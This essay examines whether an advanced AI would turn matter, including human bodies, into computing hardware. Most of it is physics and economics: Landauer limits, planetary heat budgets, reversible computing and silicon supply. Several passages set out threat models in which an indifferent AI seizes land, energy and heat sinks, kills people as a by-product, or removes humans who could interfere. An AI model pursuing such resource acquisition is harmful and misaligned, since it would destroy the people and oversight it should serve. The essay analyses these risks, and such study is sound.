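# Whether advanced AI would turn ordinary matter into computers

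## The claim that AI would use our atoms, and the terms needed to judge it

Computers are made of matter, use energy and give off heat. An economy run mainly by advanced AI might use far more computing than exists today, which would require more material, more power and more places to put the heat. Some writers on the risks of AI have argued that a sufficiently powerful system could get these by taking apart things people care about, including people themselves. Whether that would be worthwhile depends partly on physics and partly on economics.

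The best-known statement of the idea comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that works on AI risk. In a chapter for the Oxford University Press volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that an AI could kill people without hating or loving them, because they are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

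The sentence comes from a scenario in which Yudkowsky imagined an AI inventing molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom, perhaps a week after it first becomes able to work out how proteins fold. (He acknowledged that the timetable was imagined.) The AI can then rearrange all the matter in the Solar System, and nobody can stop it. People die in this scenario unless the AI's goals give specific weight to what happens to living things. The claim therefore depends on three conditions: the AI can rearrange matter on a huge scale; it is indifferent, meaning it neither values nor dislikes humans and other living things; and the atoms in a human body are of at least some use to it.

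Yudkowsky did not argue that human atoms are especially good material, that an AI would go looking for them, or that the "something else" would be a computer. He also gave no figure for the atoms' value or for the resources needed to collect them.

He came closer to giving a figure in a later exchange with Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University. Caplan (2016) quotes him asking which steps of the argument Caplan denied. One step was that a paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, could make them out of your atoms, so leaving you alive "represents an opportunity cost". Caplan agreed that AIs are not automatically nice. The economic wording improves on the original because an opportunity cost has a size, which can be enormous or so small that nobody acts on it. Miners leave the gold in seawater, for example, because extracting it would cost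 more than the gold would fetch. The 2008 remark establishes only that an AI could use our atoms, not that it would find them worth using.

The usual argument that an AI with an unrelated goal would seek matter comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. He argued in 2008 that almost any advanced AI system would tend to acquire resources and use them efficiently, because resources help with nearly every goal. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* lists time, space, matter and free energy (energy available to do work) among these resources, and says an AI could turn them into things such as extra hardware, backups and protection. More computing would help a system pursue almost any aim, including making paperclips, so such a system would have a reason to turn matter into computers. But the two tendencies can conflict. The drive to acquire resources gives an AI a reason to take fields,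 forests and people, while the drive to use resources efficiently gives it a reason to leave alone anything that takes more resources to process than it yields.

### Chips and computronium

A computing substrate is the physical material that does the computing. Today it is almost always a silicon chip, whose ingredients, power consumption and price are known. Computronium is a hypothetical material that no one has made.

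The idea goes back to Tommaso Toffoli and Norman Margolus of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who in 1991 described what they called programmable matter, made of many tiny computing elements spread through space, each exchanging signals only with its nearest neighbours. The science writer Philip Ball (2014) traces the term to them and treats their proposal as speculation. He describes total mastery over matter as little more than a fantasy at the time.

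There was still a serious argument behind it. Margolus (1993), in *CAM-8*, argued that only machines organized like physics itself, with each spot affected only by the spots next to it, can reach the greatest density of computing that physics allows. A program that works this way is called a cellular automaton. In one of his examples, the cells lie on a checkerboard and each holds a 0 or a 1. The machine updates all the black squares while the white ones stay fixed, then updates the white squares while the black ones stay fixed. It flips a cell if exactly two of its four neighbours hold a 1. Applying the rule twice in a row to the same colour returns every cell to its original value. This reversibility makes the scheme attractive as hardware, because a computer that never discards information can in principle avoid the minimum heat released by erasing it (the Landauer limit).

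Margolus (1999), in *Crystalline Computation*, expected that "in the distant future" the most powerful general-purpose computers would be large crystals of identical reversible elements. Identical elements are easier to design, control, build and test, and the programmer can put all the irregularity into the software. If the elements were the size of molecules, a small chunk of this computronium would have more memory and processing power than all the world's computers in 1999 combined. This is an informed guess, since Margolus had built cellular-automaton machines, but he built them from ordinary memory chips rather than molecule-sized elements.

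Later writers broadened the word to mean whatever arrangement of a given amount of matter computes best. This definition doesn't specify which elements the arrangement needs, how much power it draws or whether anyone could manufacture it. The remark about atoms gets much of its force from leaving these questions unanswered. If any atoms would do, then granite, wheat and people are all raw material and differ only in how hard they are to collect. But if the best computers are still something like chips, a manufacturer needs particular elements in very pure form, and most of a wheat plant or a human body is waste.

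### Four uses for one field

A computing economy could use matter as fuel, as a site, or as a heat sink, as well as for hardware. Fuel releases energy when it burns or its atoms split. A site is ground, or room in orbit, for computers and the panels that power them. A heat sink, such as a river or a mass of air, carries heat away from the machines. Lists of resources tend to omit heat sinks, although no computer can run for long without one.

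What happens to a hectare of wheat depends on what someone wants from it. Someone who wants material for hardware would have little use for the crop. Soil and the rock below it are rich in silicon and aluminium, so they would strip off the wheat and dig a pit. Someone who wants fuel would use the plants themselves and have a reason to sow again next spring. Someone who wants a site would value the flat, drained surface, the road beside it and the sunlight above it, whether the field held wheat, barley or gravel. Someone who wants a heat sink might never enter the field, but could eventually make the wheat fail by drawing cool water from under the district and returning it hot, or by warming the air over the whole valley.

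The reasons differ in strength as well as in kind. If the hectare yields four tonnes of grain and four of straw, and each kilogram releases about 15 megajoules when it burns, the harvest holds 120 gigajoules. Sunlight averaging 150 watts per square metre brings the same hectare about 47,000 gigajoules in a year, and panels that covered the ground and turned a fifth of the light into electricity would deliver about 9,500. That is around eighty times the energy in the crop, and although the numbers are round and assumed, the gap does not depend on their details. So even if plants make poor fuel, a wheat field could still be taken for its sunlight. Each use also has its own substitutes. Sand from a desert can replace the subsoil, and a cold sea can replace the well, but neither helps a builder who needs flat land beside a road.

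Conversion means taking matter that now serves another purpose and making it into computers, their power supply or their cooling. The hectare under the panels has been converted. The wheat that grew on it died as a by-product and was not converted in any useful sense, because nobody wanted the plants. This is even clearer for wheat three farms away that is killed by hot groundwater.

The people who worry most about AI mainly fear that it would kill humans as a by-product of pursuing other goals. Nate Soares of MIRI said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs do not care about people at all, and use the world's resources for their own ends, people "tend to die as a side effect". *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, likewise describes human extinction as something that could happen while AIs rework the Earth to suit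 their goals. On this view, the usefulness of the atoms in a human body hardly matters. The worry would stand even if people made very poor raw material for computers, because it depends on how much land, heat and sunlight the machines take, and on how much they would lose by taking less. An AI might also kill people because they could interfere with it or build a rival to it. That motive is also unrelated to the usefulness of their atoms, and it calls for a different kind of argument.

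### Three stages of industry

How useful a field's atoms would be to an AI depends on the industry available to process them. Today's chip industry needs human workers at every step, from mines and chemical plants to the factories that print the circuits. At this stage, a chip shortage would come from a lack of factories, skilled people and electricity far more than a lack of atoms, so digging up farmland for its silicon would not relieve it. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run future of AI, points out that an AI that killed everyone before it could run its own supply chain would risk destroying itself, so the act would look more like a murder-suicide than a route to power. This dependence would stop protecting people once the AI could run the supply chain without them.

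It would end with self-replicating industry on Earth, in which factories, robots and power plants can build copies of themselves without human labour. An industry that doubled every year would be about a thousand times larger after ten years and a million times larger after twenty. At some point, growth would be limited by land, energy and the removal of heat rather than by labour and factory space. Fields and forests also use these things. Yudkowsky's scenario begins at roughly this point, since his AI gets past the chip industry in a week.

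If self-replicating machines could work on the Moon, on asteroids or on Mercury, industry would spread across the Solar System. The Earth, which catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light, would then be one of many sites, meaning places that offer computers matter, energy and cooling. The abundance elsewhere would make any given field on Earth less attractive to build on, but it would not remove the danger of by-products. For example, a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors in orbit around the Sun, could shade the Earth without taking any of its atoms.

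The stages may overlap or arrive in a different order. If they do come in this order, the pressure on the Earth is probably greatest late in the self-replicating stage, when industry is large enough to crowd out living things but has not yet made other sites easy to use. The length of that period then becomes important, possibly more so than the amount of ore available.

### What it is worth, and to whom

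Such cases can be decided mostly with two terms from economics, opportunity cost and marginal value. Consider a baker with one oven, which holds forty loaves. If she uses it for an hour to bake a wedding cake, she gives up the forty loaves she could have baked instead. The opportunity cost of the cake is what the oven would have earned in its best other use. It is a real cost even though she doesn't pay it to anyone. The marginal value of an oven is what one more would add. If customers go home without bread every morning, a second oven will earn her a good deal, but a tenth will earn almost nothing once everyone nearby has enough bread. The marginal value of another oven can therefore be close to zero even when her whole livelihood depends on the ovens she already has.

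The marginal value of computing is likewise what one more unit is worth to whoever would use it. This value need not stay high, and cheap computing does not guarantee demand. Margolus, who designed the cellular-automaton machine CAM-8, reports that it was about a thousand times as cost-effective as a conventional supercomputer for the simulations it suited, yet few people adopted it. He explains that researchers already had supercomputers with good, familiar software, that the simulations suited fluid flow less well than he had hoped, and that funding for parallel computers dried up. This is one designer's explanation of one machine's poor reception, and an AI economy might have far more demand for computing. Still, anyone who argues that AI would convert everything within reach is assuming that more computing would be worth buying even after a vast amount had been built.

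Opportunity cost applies to using matter as well as to leaving it alone. Yudkowsky applied it to leaving a person alive, which forgoes whatever the atoms could have become. But a robot that spends a month clearing a wheat field can't spend that month on a bare hillside or an asteroid, and if the other job would have yielded more computing, clearing the field was a mistake. An AI with enough machines might do both. That complicates the comparison, but it still matters because the machines doing the less rewarding job could usually have been building more machines.

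The wheat also has a value, which depends on who is assessing it. One version of the question assumes a single indifferent AI with full control of the Earth. It owes the farmer nothing, no court can restrain it, and it places no value on the bread the field would have produced. The field survives only if the AI has a better use for its machines, or if some of its goals happen to need the field. Full control is a strong assumption. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that an AI that might defeat humanity, but could not be confident of doing so, would have less motive for conflict as well as less chance of success. Much would depend on how well it expected to do by cooperating.

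The other version assumes a market with many AIs and many owners, some of them human. Bread has value in this market because people will pay for it. The farmer can refuse to sell her field, or ask a price high enough that the builders choose the hillside instead. She can also agree to sell, and the field may then be covered with panels even if an indifferent AI would have had no use for it. Refusing to sell does not stop a neighbour's computers from heating her groundwater until her wheat dies. In that case she receives no payment unless the law gives her a claim against the neighbour.

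## What limits computing: energy, heat or mass

Converting matter into computers is worthwhile only if a shortage of matter limits computing. At present, neither matter nor energy is the limit. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, estimates that the world uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts (20 trillion) and that data centres use roughly a quarter of one per cent of that. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, noted that an H100, then one of the leading AI chips, sold for about $30,000, while the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000, so most of a buyer's money went on having the chip made rather than on powering it.

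Self-replicating industry would change that ratio, because the price of a chip could fall towards the cost of its raw materials and the energy used to make it. The next resource to run out would then depend on how much energy a computation needs, where the heat can go, and how much hardware it takes to save energy.

### The least energy a bit can cost

The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release at least

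E = kT ln 2

of heat. Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the absolute temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At 300 kelvins, a warm room, this Landauer limit comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The reason is that a bit which might have held 0 or 1 now holds 0 whatever its history, so the machine has lost a distinction, and the second law of thermodynamics requires at least as much disorder to appear somewhere else.

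Ordinary chips constantly erase information. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs, and the gate keeps no record of which. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) estimates that most processors discard many bits in every clock cycle, perhaps as many as one per gate.

How far above the limit do the best chips stand? NVIDIA, which designs many of the chips used for AI, advertises a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 of its 2026 Rubin processors that performs 1.4 × 10²¹ four-bit operations per second. Dividing one figure by the other gives 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation, or 25 million times the Landauer limit. (These are a vendor's peak figures, and real programs get less.)

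But an operation involves much more than erasing one bit, and Sharma warns that a table listing both in one column compares different quantities. Ho and colleagues estimate that even a very well-designed chip would switch between 30 and 3,000 transistors for each four-bit operation. By that estimate, the Rubin site uses roughly 8,000 to 800,000 times the Landauer limit per switch. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) gives a similar range for modern logic gates, from a thousand to a million times the limit.

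The same paper also reports a far larger gap, about 5 × 10¹⁹, between the energy a language model uses to produce one token (a fragment of a word) and the energy needed to erase the dozen or so bits the paper assigns to that token. Most of the difference comes from the trillion or so operations the model performs for each token. Better software might remove many of them, but the Landauer limit does not show how many.

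Chips of the present kind cannot get close to the Landauer limit. A transistor needs perhaps ten to a hundred times kT ln 2 to hold its state reliably against thermal noise, and charging the wires between transistors takes more energy. From these two energy requirements, Ho and colleagues calculated a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, about 200 times better than the H100, with an uncertainty of roughly a factor of five either way. Each operation would still use some 74,000 times the energy set by the Landauer limit. Newer chips have achieved little of this possible improvement. At 16-bit precision, the Rubin site performs 1.6 × 10¹² operations per joule with its overheads included, compared with 1.4 × 10¹² for the H100 chip alone.

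*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the energy floor much nearer, at around 100 femtojoules (10⁻¹³ joules) per operation. NVIDIA's advertised figure for four-bit arithmetic is already lower, so this can't be the floor for every kind of operation, though it may be about right for more demanding ones. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by about 40% a year, and demand for computing grows faster. At 40% a year, a two-hundredfold gain takes about sixteen years. After that, getting more computing from ordinary chips would take proportionally more energy.

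### How much heat the Earth can shed

Almost all the energy a computer uses ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. The planet absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight and radiates about the same amount. If industry added another 1%, or 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts, it would be using some sixty times as much energy as people use now. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so the planet would need to become a quarter of 1% hotter to restore the balance. The Earth radiates to space like a body at 255 kelvins, so that is a warming of about 0.6 kelvins.

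Adding heat equal to 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs would put an extra 2.4 watts on every square metre, a little under two thirds of the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Adding 10% would warm the planet by about 6 kelvins before feedbacks. Feedbacks would raise that figure, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground. An economy that doubled its energy use every year would reach 1% in six years and 10% in just over nine.

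How much heat computing adds to the Earth depends on the energy source. A fission plant releases energy that would otherwise have stayed in atomic nuclei, and if it turns a third of its heat into electricity, the Earth gains three joules of heat for each joule the computers receive. Fusion that drove a steam turbine would have a similar effect. Power beamed down from orbit adds less heat because the collector sheds part of its waste heat in space, but the beam carries sunlight that would have missed the Earth, so every joule that arrives is new heat.

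Solar panels on the ground use light that has already arrived. Most of it would have warmed the ground anyway, and it ends as heat whether or not it passes through a computer first. The panels add heat only to the extent that they are darker than whatever they cover. Take panels that reflect a tenth of the light and convert a fifth of it to electricity. Over dark ocean they add almost nothing. Over a wheat field that reflects a fifth of the light, they add about half a joule for each joule of electricity. Over pale desert that reflects 35%, the figure is about one and a quarter, no better than a beam from orbit, and over bright ice it is worse than a fission plant. (The air would have caught some of the reflected light, so the true figures are a little lower.)

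Carl Shulman set out an energy budget for a fully automated economy in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. He supposed that industry harvests 5% or 10% of the 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight that reach the top of the atmosphere. That would give each person alive roughly a million watts, about 400 times present use and enough to run 50,000 brain-equivalents at the human brain's 20 watts.

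The budget of a million watts for each of eight billion people is generous, and meeting it would strain the planet whatever the power source. It equals about 7% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. If it all came from fusion or fission, the delivered power alone would warm the planet by about 4 kelvins before feedbacks. If it came from solar panels of today's efficiency, under sunlight averaging 150 watts per square metre, they would cover about half the Earth's surface, including the oceans. Panels twice as efficient, which Shulman thinks possible, would still cover a quarter. Ground solar therefore eases the heat problem but competes with fields and forests for area. Shulman points out that most sunlight falls on oceans and Antarctica, so farmland need not be used first.

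This ceiling protects living things only if someone enforces it. NVIDIA lists an inlet temperature of 45 °C for cooling its Rubin racks, and humid air at that temperature would kill people. Ho and colleagues assume chips can run at up to 100 °C. A hotter Earth also radiates more heat, so an indifferent AI could keep adding heat long after harvests failed. It would stop when the heat impaired its own equipment or when building elsewhere took fewer resources.

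Shulman estimates that the rest of the Solar System offers about two billion times as much solar energy and capacity to get rid of heat as the Earth does. The energy ratio follows from the Sun's output of 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, of which the Earth intercepts about 2 × 10¹⁷. If energy use doubled every year, it would take about thirty-one years to grow from the amount the Earth intercepts to the Sun's whole output. Until then, energy and cooling would be plentiful in space, and the difficulty would be building the equipment to use them.

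### Colder computers need larger radiators

The Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, so a colder computer can erase more bits with the same energy. In space, though, a computer has to radiate its heat away, and cold objects radiate feebly. For a computer that works at the limit, with power P and temperature T,

bits erased per second = P / (kT ln 2)

radiator area = P / (σT⁴)

where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. The second formula assumes a perfectly black radiator facing an empty sky. Halving the temperature doubles the erasures and requires sixteen times the radiator. Here is what that means for one gigawatt, with a radiator assumed to weigh one kilogram per square metre.

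| Temperature | Bits erased per second | Radiator area | Radiator mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K | 3.5 × 10²⁹ | 2.2 km² | 2,200 tonnes |
| 150 K | 7.0 × 10²⁹ | 35 km² | 35,000 tonnes |
| 75 K | 1.4 × 10³⁰ | 560 km² | 560,000 tonnes |
| 30 K | 3.5 × 10³⁰ | 22,000 km² | 22 million tonnes |

The last radiator is about the size of Wales and gives a tenfold improvement over the first. Using a refrigerator instead would save no energy. To keep a chip at 30 kelvins while releasing its heat at 300, even a perfect refrigerator uses nine joules for each joule it removes, which exactly cancels the saving from running the chip colder.

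This is how demand for matter could arise in an economy with plenty of it, but the returns from adding radiator area diminish steeply. Combining the two formulas shows that erasures per second grow as P to the power ¾ times the radiator area to the power ¼. Doubling the power with the same radiator gives 68% more erasures per second, while doubling the radiator area at the same power gives 19% more. As long as there is sunlight left to catch, more collectors are usually the better use of material. The calculation also assumes computers that operate at the Landauer limit. Voltages and wires set the energy use of today's chips, so chilling them would not save energy in proportion to the drop in temperature.

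Once collectors had caught all the Sun's light, running computers at lower temperatures would be one of the few ways left to get more computation from it. The best-known design is the Matrioshka brain, a set of shells around a star named after Russian nesting dolls. Each shell is made of computers that run on the waste heat of the shell inside it and radiate at a lower temperature. Scharf and Witkowski (2023), in *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone From the Bottom Up with Computational Zones*, suggest that astronomers could recognise these structures as cool sources of far-infrared light, but call the scenario entirely hypothetical.

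To radiate the Sun's whole output at 300 kelvins, a shell needs a radius 1.7 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. At one kilogram per square metre, it would weigh about a seventh as much as the Earth. At 100 kelvins, the radius grows to 15 times the Earth's distance, between Saturn and Uranus, and the shell weighs as much as eleven Earths, more than five times the mass of all the rocky planets. The colder shell allows three times as many erasures, but a signal takes more than four hours to cross it. Sheets a hundred times thinner would reduce its mass to about a ninth of the Earth's, so the mass needed depends heavily on how light engineers could make a radiator.

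At the Landauer limit, and with ideal engines, nested shells around a star can perform no more erasures per second than a single shell at the outermost temperature. If L is the star's output, a shell at temperature T₁ can perform (L / k ln 2) × (1/T₁ − 1/T_star) erasures per second. A second shell at T₂, powered by the first shell's waste heat, adds (L / k ln 2) × (1/T₂ − 1/T₁). When the two are added, the T₁ terms cancel, leaving the rate for a single shell at T₂. Nesting does help hardware that uses a fixed amount of energy per operation whatever its temperature, as ordinary chips roughly do. For such hardware, shells at 400, 200 and 100 kelvins could extract about twice as much useful work as a single shell at 100.

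### Reversible computing

A computer that never erased information, like the crystals of reversible elements that Margolus imagined, would in principle escape the Landauer limit. The inputs of each gate would have to be recoverable from its outputs. For example, a gate can take two bits and output the first unchanged, along with a bit that indicates whether the two differ. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* says the only way around the limit is to use logically reversible operations on circuits that recover their electrical energy instead of losing it as heat.

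A programmer can turn any computation into a reversible one. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) describes the standard method. The machine keeps every intermediate result, copies out the answer, then runs all the steps backwards to its starting state. Only setting the inputs and writing the answer has to use energy, but the machine does about twice the work and needs memory for all the intermediate results.

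Speed takes more energy than memory does. In the simplest model of such circuits, the energy lost per step is proportional to how fast the circuit runs, because slow charging wastes less energy than fast charging. If a builder replaces one machine with ten identical ones, each running at a tenth of the speed, together they complete the same number of steps per second and give off a tenth of the heat. A hundred machines, each running at a hundredth of the speed, give off a hundredth of the heat. A builder who is short of sunlight or cooling therefore has a reason to want more matter, with no obvious point at which to stop.

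Errors limit even reversible computers, because correcting an error means erasing the wrong value, which takes energy. Sandberg and colleagues note that errors become rarer at low temperatures and when bits are larger and heavier, so reducing errors uses more material. Creating new blank memory also takes energy, at least kT ln 2 per bit.

Much of the case for wanting ordinary atoms therefore depends on reversible chips replacing present ones. Ho and colleagues leave reversible designs out of their estimate because these would require a substantial redesign of chips, with signals timed to arrive together. Their ceiling for ordinary chips would no longer limit computing if that redesign succeeded, and an AI with great engineering talent might well manage it. Builders using irreversible chips would run short of energy and cooling long before they ran short of rock, but they could use very large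 amounts of matter if they had slow reversible chips.

### Waiting for a colder universe

The faint radiation left over from the Big Bang keeps space near 3 kelvins, and that temperature falls as the universe expands. Sandberg and colleagues argued that a civilization that wants to do as much computing as possible in total should therefore gather its resources early and use them late. They called this aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot summer, and offered it as an explanation for why nobody has seen aliens.

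Their reasoning starts from kT ln 2, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. This minimum is proportional to temperature, so a joule can erase more bits as the universe cools. After about 1.4 trillion years, the temperature levels off at some 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvins, and a joule could then erase 10³⁰ times as many bits as today. They estimate that the mass of the Earth, converted to energy at that time, could power more computing than the entire observable universe could if it were converted now. They concede that the practical gain is smaller. Below about 10⁻⁸ kelvins, which the universe will reach in some 270 billion years, quantum effects rather than heat cause most errors, and waiting longer helps less.

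Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, object that the argument assumes the disorder created by erasing bits can only go into the background radiation. The present universe has many other places to put it. For example, an engine running between two bodies at different temperatures can power the erasing and push the disorder into the cooler body until both reach the same temperature. The number of bits this erases depends only on how far from equilibrium the two bodies were at the start, so waiting for the background radiation to cool gains nothing.

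On this analysis, waiting helps a civilization only after it controls all the matter it can reach and has used that matter until it is all at the same temperature. Until then, the cooling of space gives the civilization an extra reason to seize matter, even matter with no usable energy. An insulated box of inert material can trap some of today's background radiation, which the civilization can later use as another place to put disorder.

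The reply is the more convincing of the two. It writes out the model that the original paper left informal, recovers the original result from it, and identifies the assumption that produces it. Sandberg had confirmed that the reply summarised the argument fairly. The reply also states that its model ignores much of cosmology. An industry that runs on sunlight has a simpler reason not to wait, because any light it doesn't capture is lost.

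The two papers differ less about the Earth's prospects than their titles suggest. In both, the civilization would take control of matter early. In the first, it would then leave most of the matter idle for an immense time, whereas in the second it would start using the matter at once.

### When mass counts as energy

The Landauer limit concerns the energy a computer uses up, but in 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd derived a different limit, based on the energy a computer contains. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for a system to change from one state to a clearly different one, and this time is shorter the more energy the system has. A system with energy E can make at most 2E/πħ such changes per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. According to Einstein's E = mc², a kilogram of anything contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which allows about 5 × 10⁵⁰ changes per second. Litowitz and colleagues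 report Lloyd's limit as roughly 10⁵¹ operations per second for a kilogram in a one-litre box that can store about 10³¹ bits.

At this limit chemical composition doesn't matter, since a kilogram of granite has the same energy as a kilogram of wheat or hydrogen. Jessica Taylor argues in her essay *On Eating the Sun* (2025) that because reversible computing lets a machine keep the energy it is made of, a builder needs energy mainly as a building material and much less as fuel. Nearly all the energy within several light years of the Earth is in the mass of the Sun, so the builder would take apart the Sun. The Sun loses little of this energy by shining, since a star like it radiates away less than a thousandth of its mass over its lifetime, according to Sandberg and colleagues.

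Lloyd's limit is only an upper bound, though, and nobody has a design that comes near it. A one-kilogram, one-litre computer that used all its energy for computing would be radiation at almost 600 million kelvins, which no known material could contain. An AI at the limit could compute with any kind of matter. The Sun has about 330,000 times the Earth's mass, so an AI already using the Sun would gain only about three parts in a million by adding the Earth. An AI that still had to build its machines out of solid parts would have little use for most of the Sun, which is hydrogen and helium, and a planet's usefulness to it would depend heavily on which elements the planet contained.

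## Silicon, metals and other minerals as raw material for computers

Most of the weight in a present-day computer comes from common elements. Falk, Corrêa and colleagues (2025), in *From FLOPs to Footprints*, took apart an A100, a card NVIDIA released in 2020 that many AI companies used to train their models. They baked off the plastic, ground up the rest and measured the elements in it. Of about 1.5 kilograms, 1,374 grams were copper, nearly all of it in the metal block that cools the chip. The card also held 46 grams of iron, 20 of tin and 11 of nickel. It contained only 13 grams of silicon, 9 of them in the circuit board rather than the chips, and 0.04 grams of gold.

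Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, used up the equivalent of about 5,000 GPU cards, according to one estimate. The estimate assumes that each card lasts a year and relies on leaked figures for the model's size. That many cards would weigh 7.5 tonnes, less than a lorry can carry.

The heaviest parts of an AI graphics card are also the easiest to make. *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production* (2026) attributes most of the carbon emitted in making a card to its processor and memory, and nearly all the metal depletion to its heat sink and circuit board.

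### What a megawatt of data centre contains

The cards are a small part of a data centre. An ordinary server weighs 15.8 kilograms, of which 12.3 are iron and its alloys (*Expert Assessment*, 2025). The site also contains cables, transformers, generators, pumps and chillers. Allgood and Hulak (2025) report that this power and cooling equipment contains most of a site's metals and minerals, in a World Economic Forum article titled *Metals at scale for AI at scale*.

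Estimates of the copper used in data centres vary almost fourfold, because some include power connections outside the building and because sites for different work need different wiring. Home, in *AI may not be the demand booster copper bulls expect*, cites a figure for an AI training centre in China that is more than twice the figure for a cryptocurrency mining site. For aluminium, dividing the consultancy Wood Mackenzie's forecast of peak yearly demand inside data centres by its forecast of peak yearly data-centre construction gives a rough mass per megawatt.

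| Material | Tonnes per megawatt | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All metals and minerals | 60–75 | Allgood and Hulak |
| Copper, building only | 12 | Allgood and Hulak |
| Copper, with power connections (Microsoft, Chicago) | 26 | Allgood and Hulak |
| Copper, AI training centre in China | 47 | Home |
| Aluminium, building only | roughly 20–30 | calculated from Wood Mackenzie |

The amount of steel in the buildings depends more on floor area than on power. Allgood and Hulak's examples range from a 75,000-square-metre facility to a campus of 1.7 million square metres, and work out at 120 to 130 kilograms of steel per square metre.

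Data centres use even more concrete by weight, but only a tiny share of the world's total. Gulf Times' *The data centre surge has a hidden source of carbon emissions* reports an estimate that their expansion will use 2 million tonnes of cement through 2030, enough for perhaps 15 million tonnes of concrete. The world uses about 35 billion tonnes of concrete a year, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The AI Boom Rests on Billions of Tonnes of Concrete*.

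A site also needs small amounts of much rarer elements. Gallium, for example, goes into power electronics and the devices that send data along optical fibres. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimates that data centres' demand for gallium in 2030 could reach 10% of today's supply, and that China does 95% of the refining.

### Twenty tonnes of silicon for ten million chips

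Manufacturers print chips on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon. The standard wafer is 300 millimetres across and 0.775 millimetres thick, with a volume of 55 cubic centimetres and a weight of about 128 grams. Each wafer is cut into dies, the rectangles that each hold one chip's circuits. A wafer yields around sixty large processor dies, which works out to about two grams of silicon per die. Ten million dies therefore require 167,000 wafers, or 21 tonnes of silicon.

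Silicon makes up about 28% of the Earth's crust by mass. A block of average rock three metres on each side contains enough for all ten million dies.

If each die needs 1.5 kilowatts of site power, a round figure that includes its memory and cooling, ten million dies would need 15 gigawatts of data centres. At 60 to 75 tonnes per megawatt, those sites would contain around a million tonnes of metals and minerals, nearly fifty thousand times the weight of the dies. Memory chips use more silicon than the processor does, but even with them included, silicon chips would be a tiny share of the material.

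The chip industry uses little silicon. SEMI (2026), the industry's trade association, reports that manufacturers shipped 12,973 million square inches of wafers in 2025. At the standard thickness, these would weigh about 15,000 tonnes. A layer of solid rock two metres deep and one hectare in area would contain that much silicon.

The Oregon Group's *AI data centers to drive 2% of global copper demand by 2030* quotes a much larger IEA forecast that data centres alone will use 75,000 tonnes of silicon in 2030. This is five times the weight of all wafers shipped in 2025, so the figure presumably includes silicon used in alloys or lost in refining. That amount would still equal only about 2% of world silicon demand in 2024.

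### From quartz to wafer

Purifying and shaping silicon costs far more than mining it. Quartz contains two oxygen atoms for each silicon atom. A furnace heats the quartz with carbon to about 2,000 °C, and the carbon combines with the oxygen and removes it as gas. This takes roughly 12 kilowatt-hours of electricity per kilogram of silicon, which costs about $1.20 at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. The resulting silicon is about 99% pure, which is good enough for aluminium alloys but not for chips, because a few impurity atoms per billion can ruin them.

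Refiners therefore react the silicon with hydrogen chloride to make a liquid that boils at about 32 °C. They distil the liquid repeatedly, then break down its vapour on hot rods, where very pure silicon builds up. This takes several times as much electricity as the furnace. A crystal grower then melts the pure silicon and slowly draws a single large crystal out of the melt. Diamond wire saws slice the crystal into wafers, and etching and polishing leave each one smooth to within a fifth of a nanometre, about the width of an atom.

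The crucible that holds the molten silicon must be made of unusually pure quartz, which is hard to find in nature. Much of the world's supply comes from around one town, Spruce Pine in North Carolina. Manufacturers can make a synthetic version at higher cost.

Dividing SEMI's revenue figure by the weight of the wafers gives a price of about $750 per kilogram, several hundred times the cost of the furnace's electricity. At that price, a 300-millimetre wafer is worth just under $100, and the silicon under one large die about $1.60. NVIDIA's H100 sold for about $30,000. Memory and NVIDIA's profit made up part of the difference, but much of the rest paid for turning a blank wafer into circuits. This takes around three months and a thousand or more steps, some on machines that cost a couple of hundred million dollars each. A chip factory also uses on the order of a thousand kilowatt-hours per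 advanced wafer, while producing the blank takes tens of kilowatt-hours.

Self-replicating industry would remove wages, and perhaps profits, from the cost of making chips. It would still have to build the machines that turn quartz into chips, and an AI that wanted more chips could not use the quartz until those machines existed.

### Shortages without a shortage of silicon

During the AI building boom in 2025, silicon wafer shipments rose by 5.8% while revenue fell by 1.2%, according to SEMI, so the average price per square inch fell by about 7%. The price should have gone up if chipmakers had been competing for scarce silicon. SEMI (2025) had forecast that autumn that shipments would set a new record by 2028, which implies that wafer makers had sold more in some earlier year and had spare capacity.

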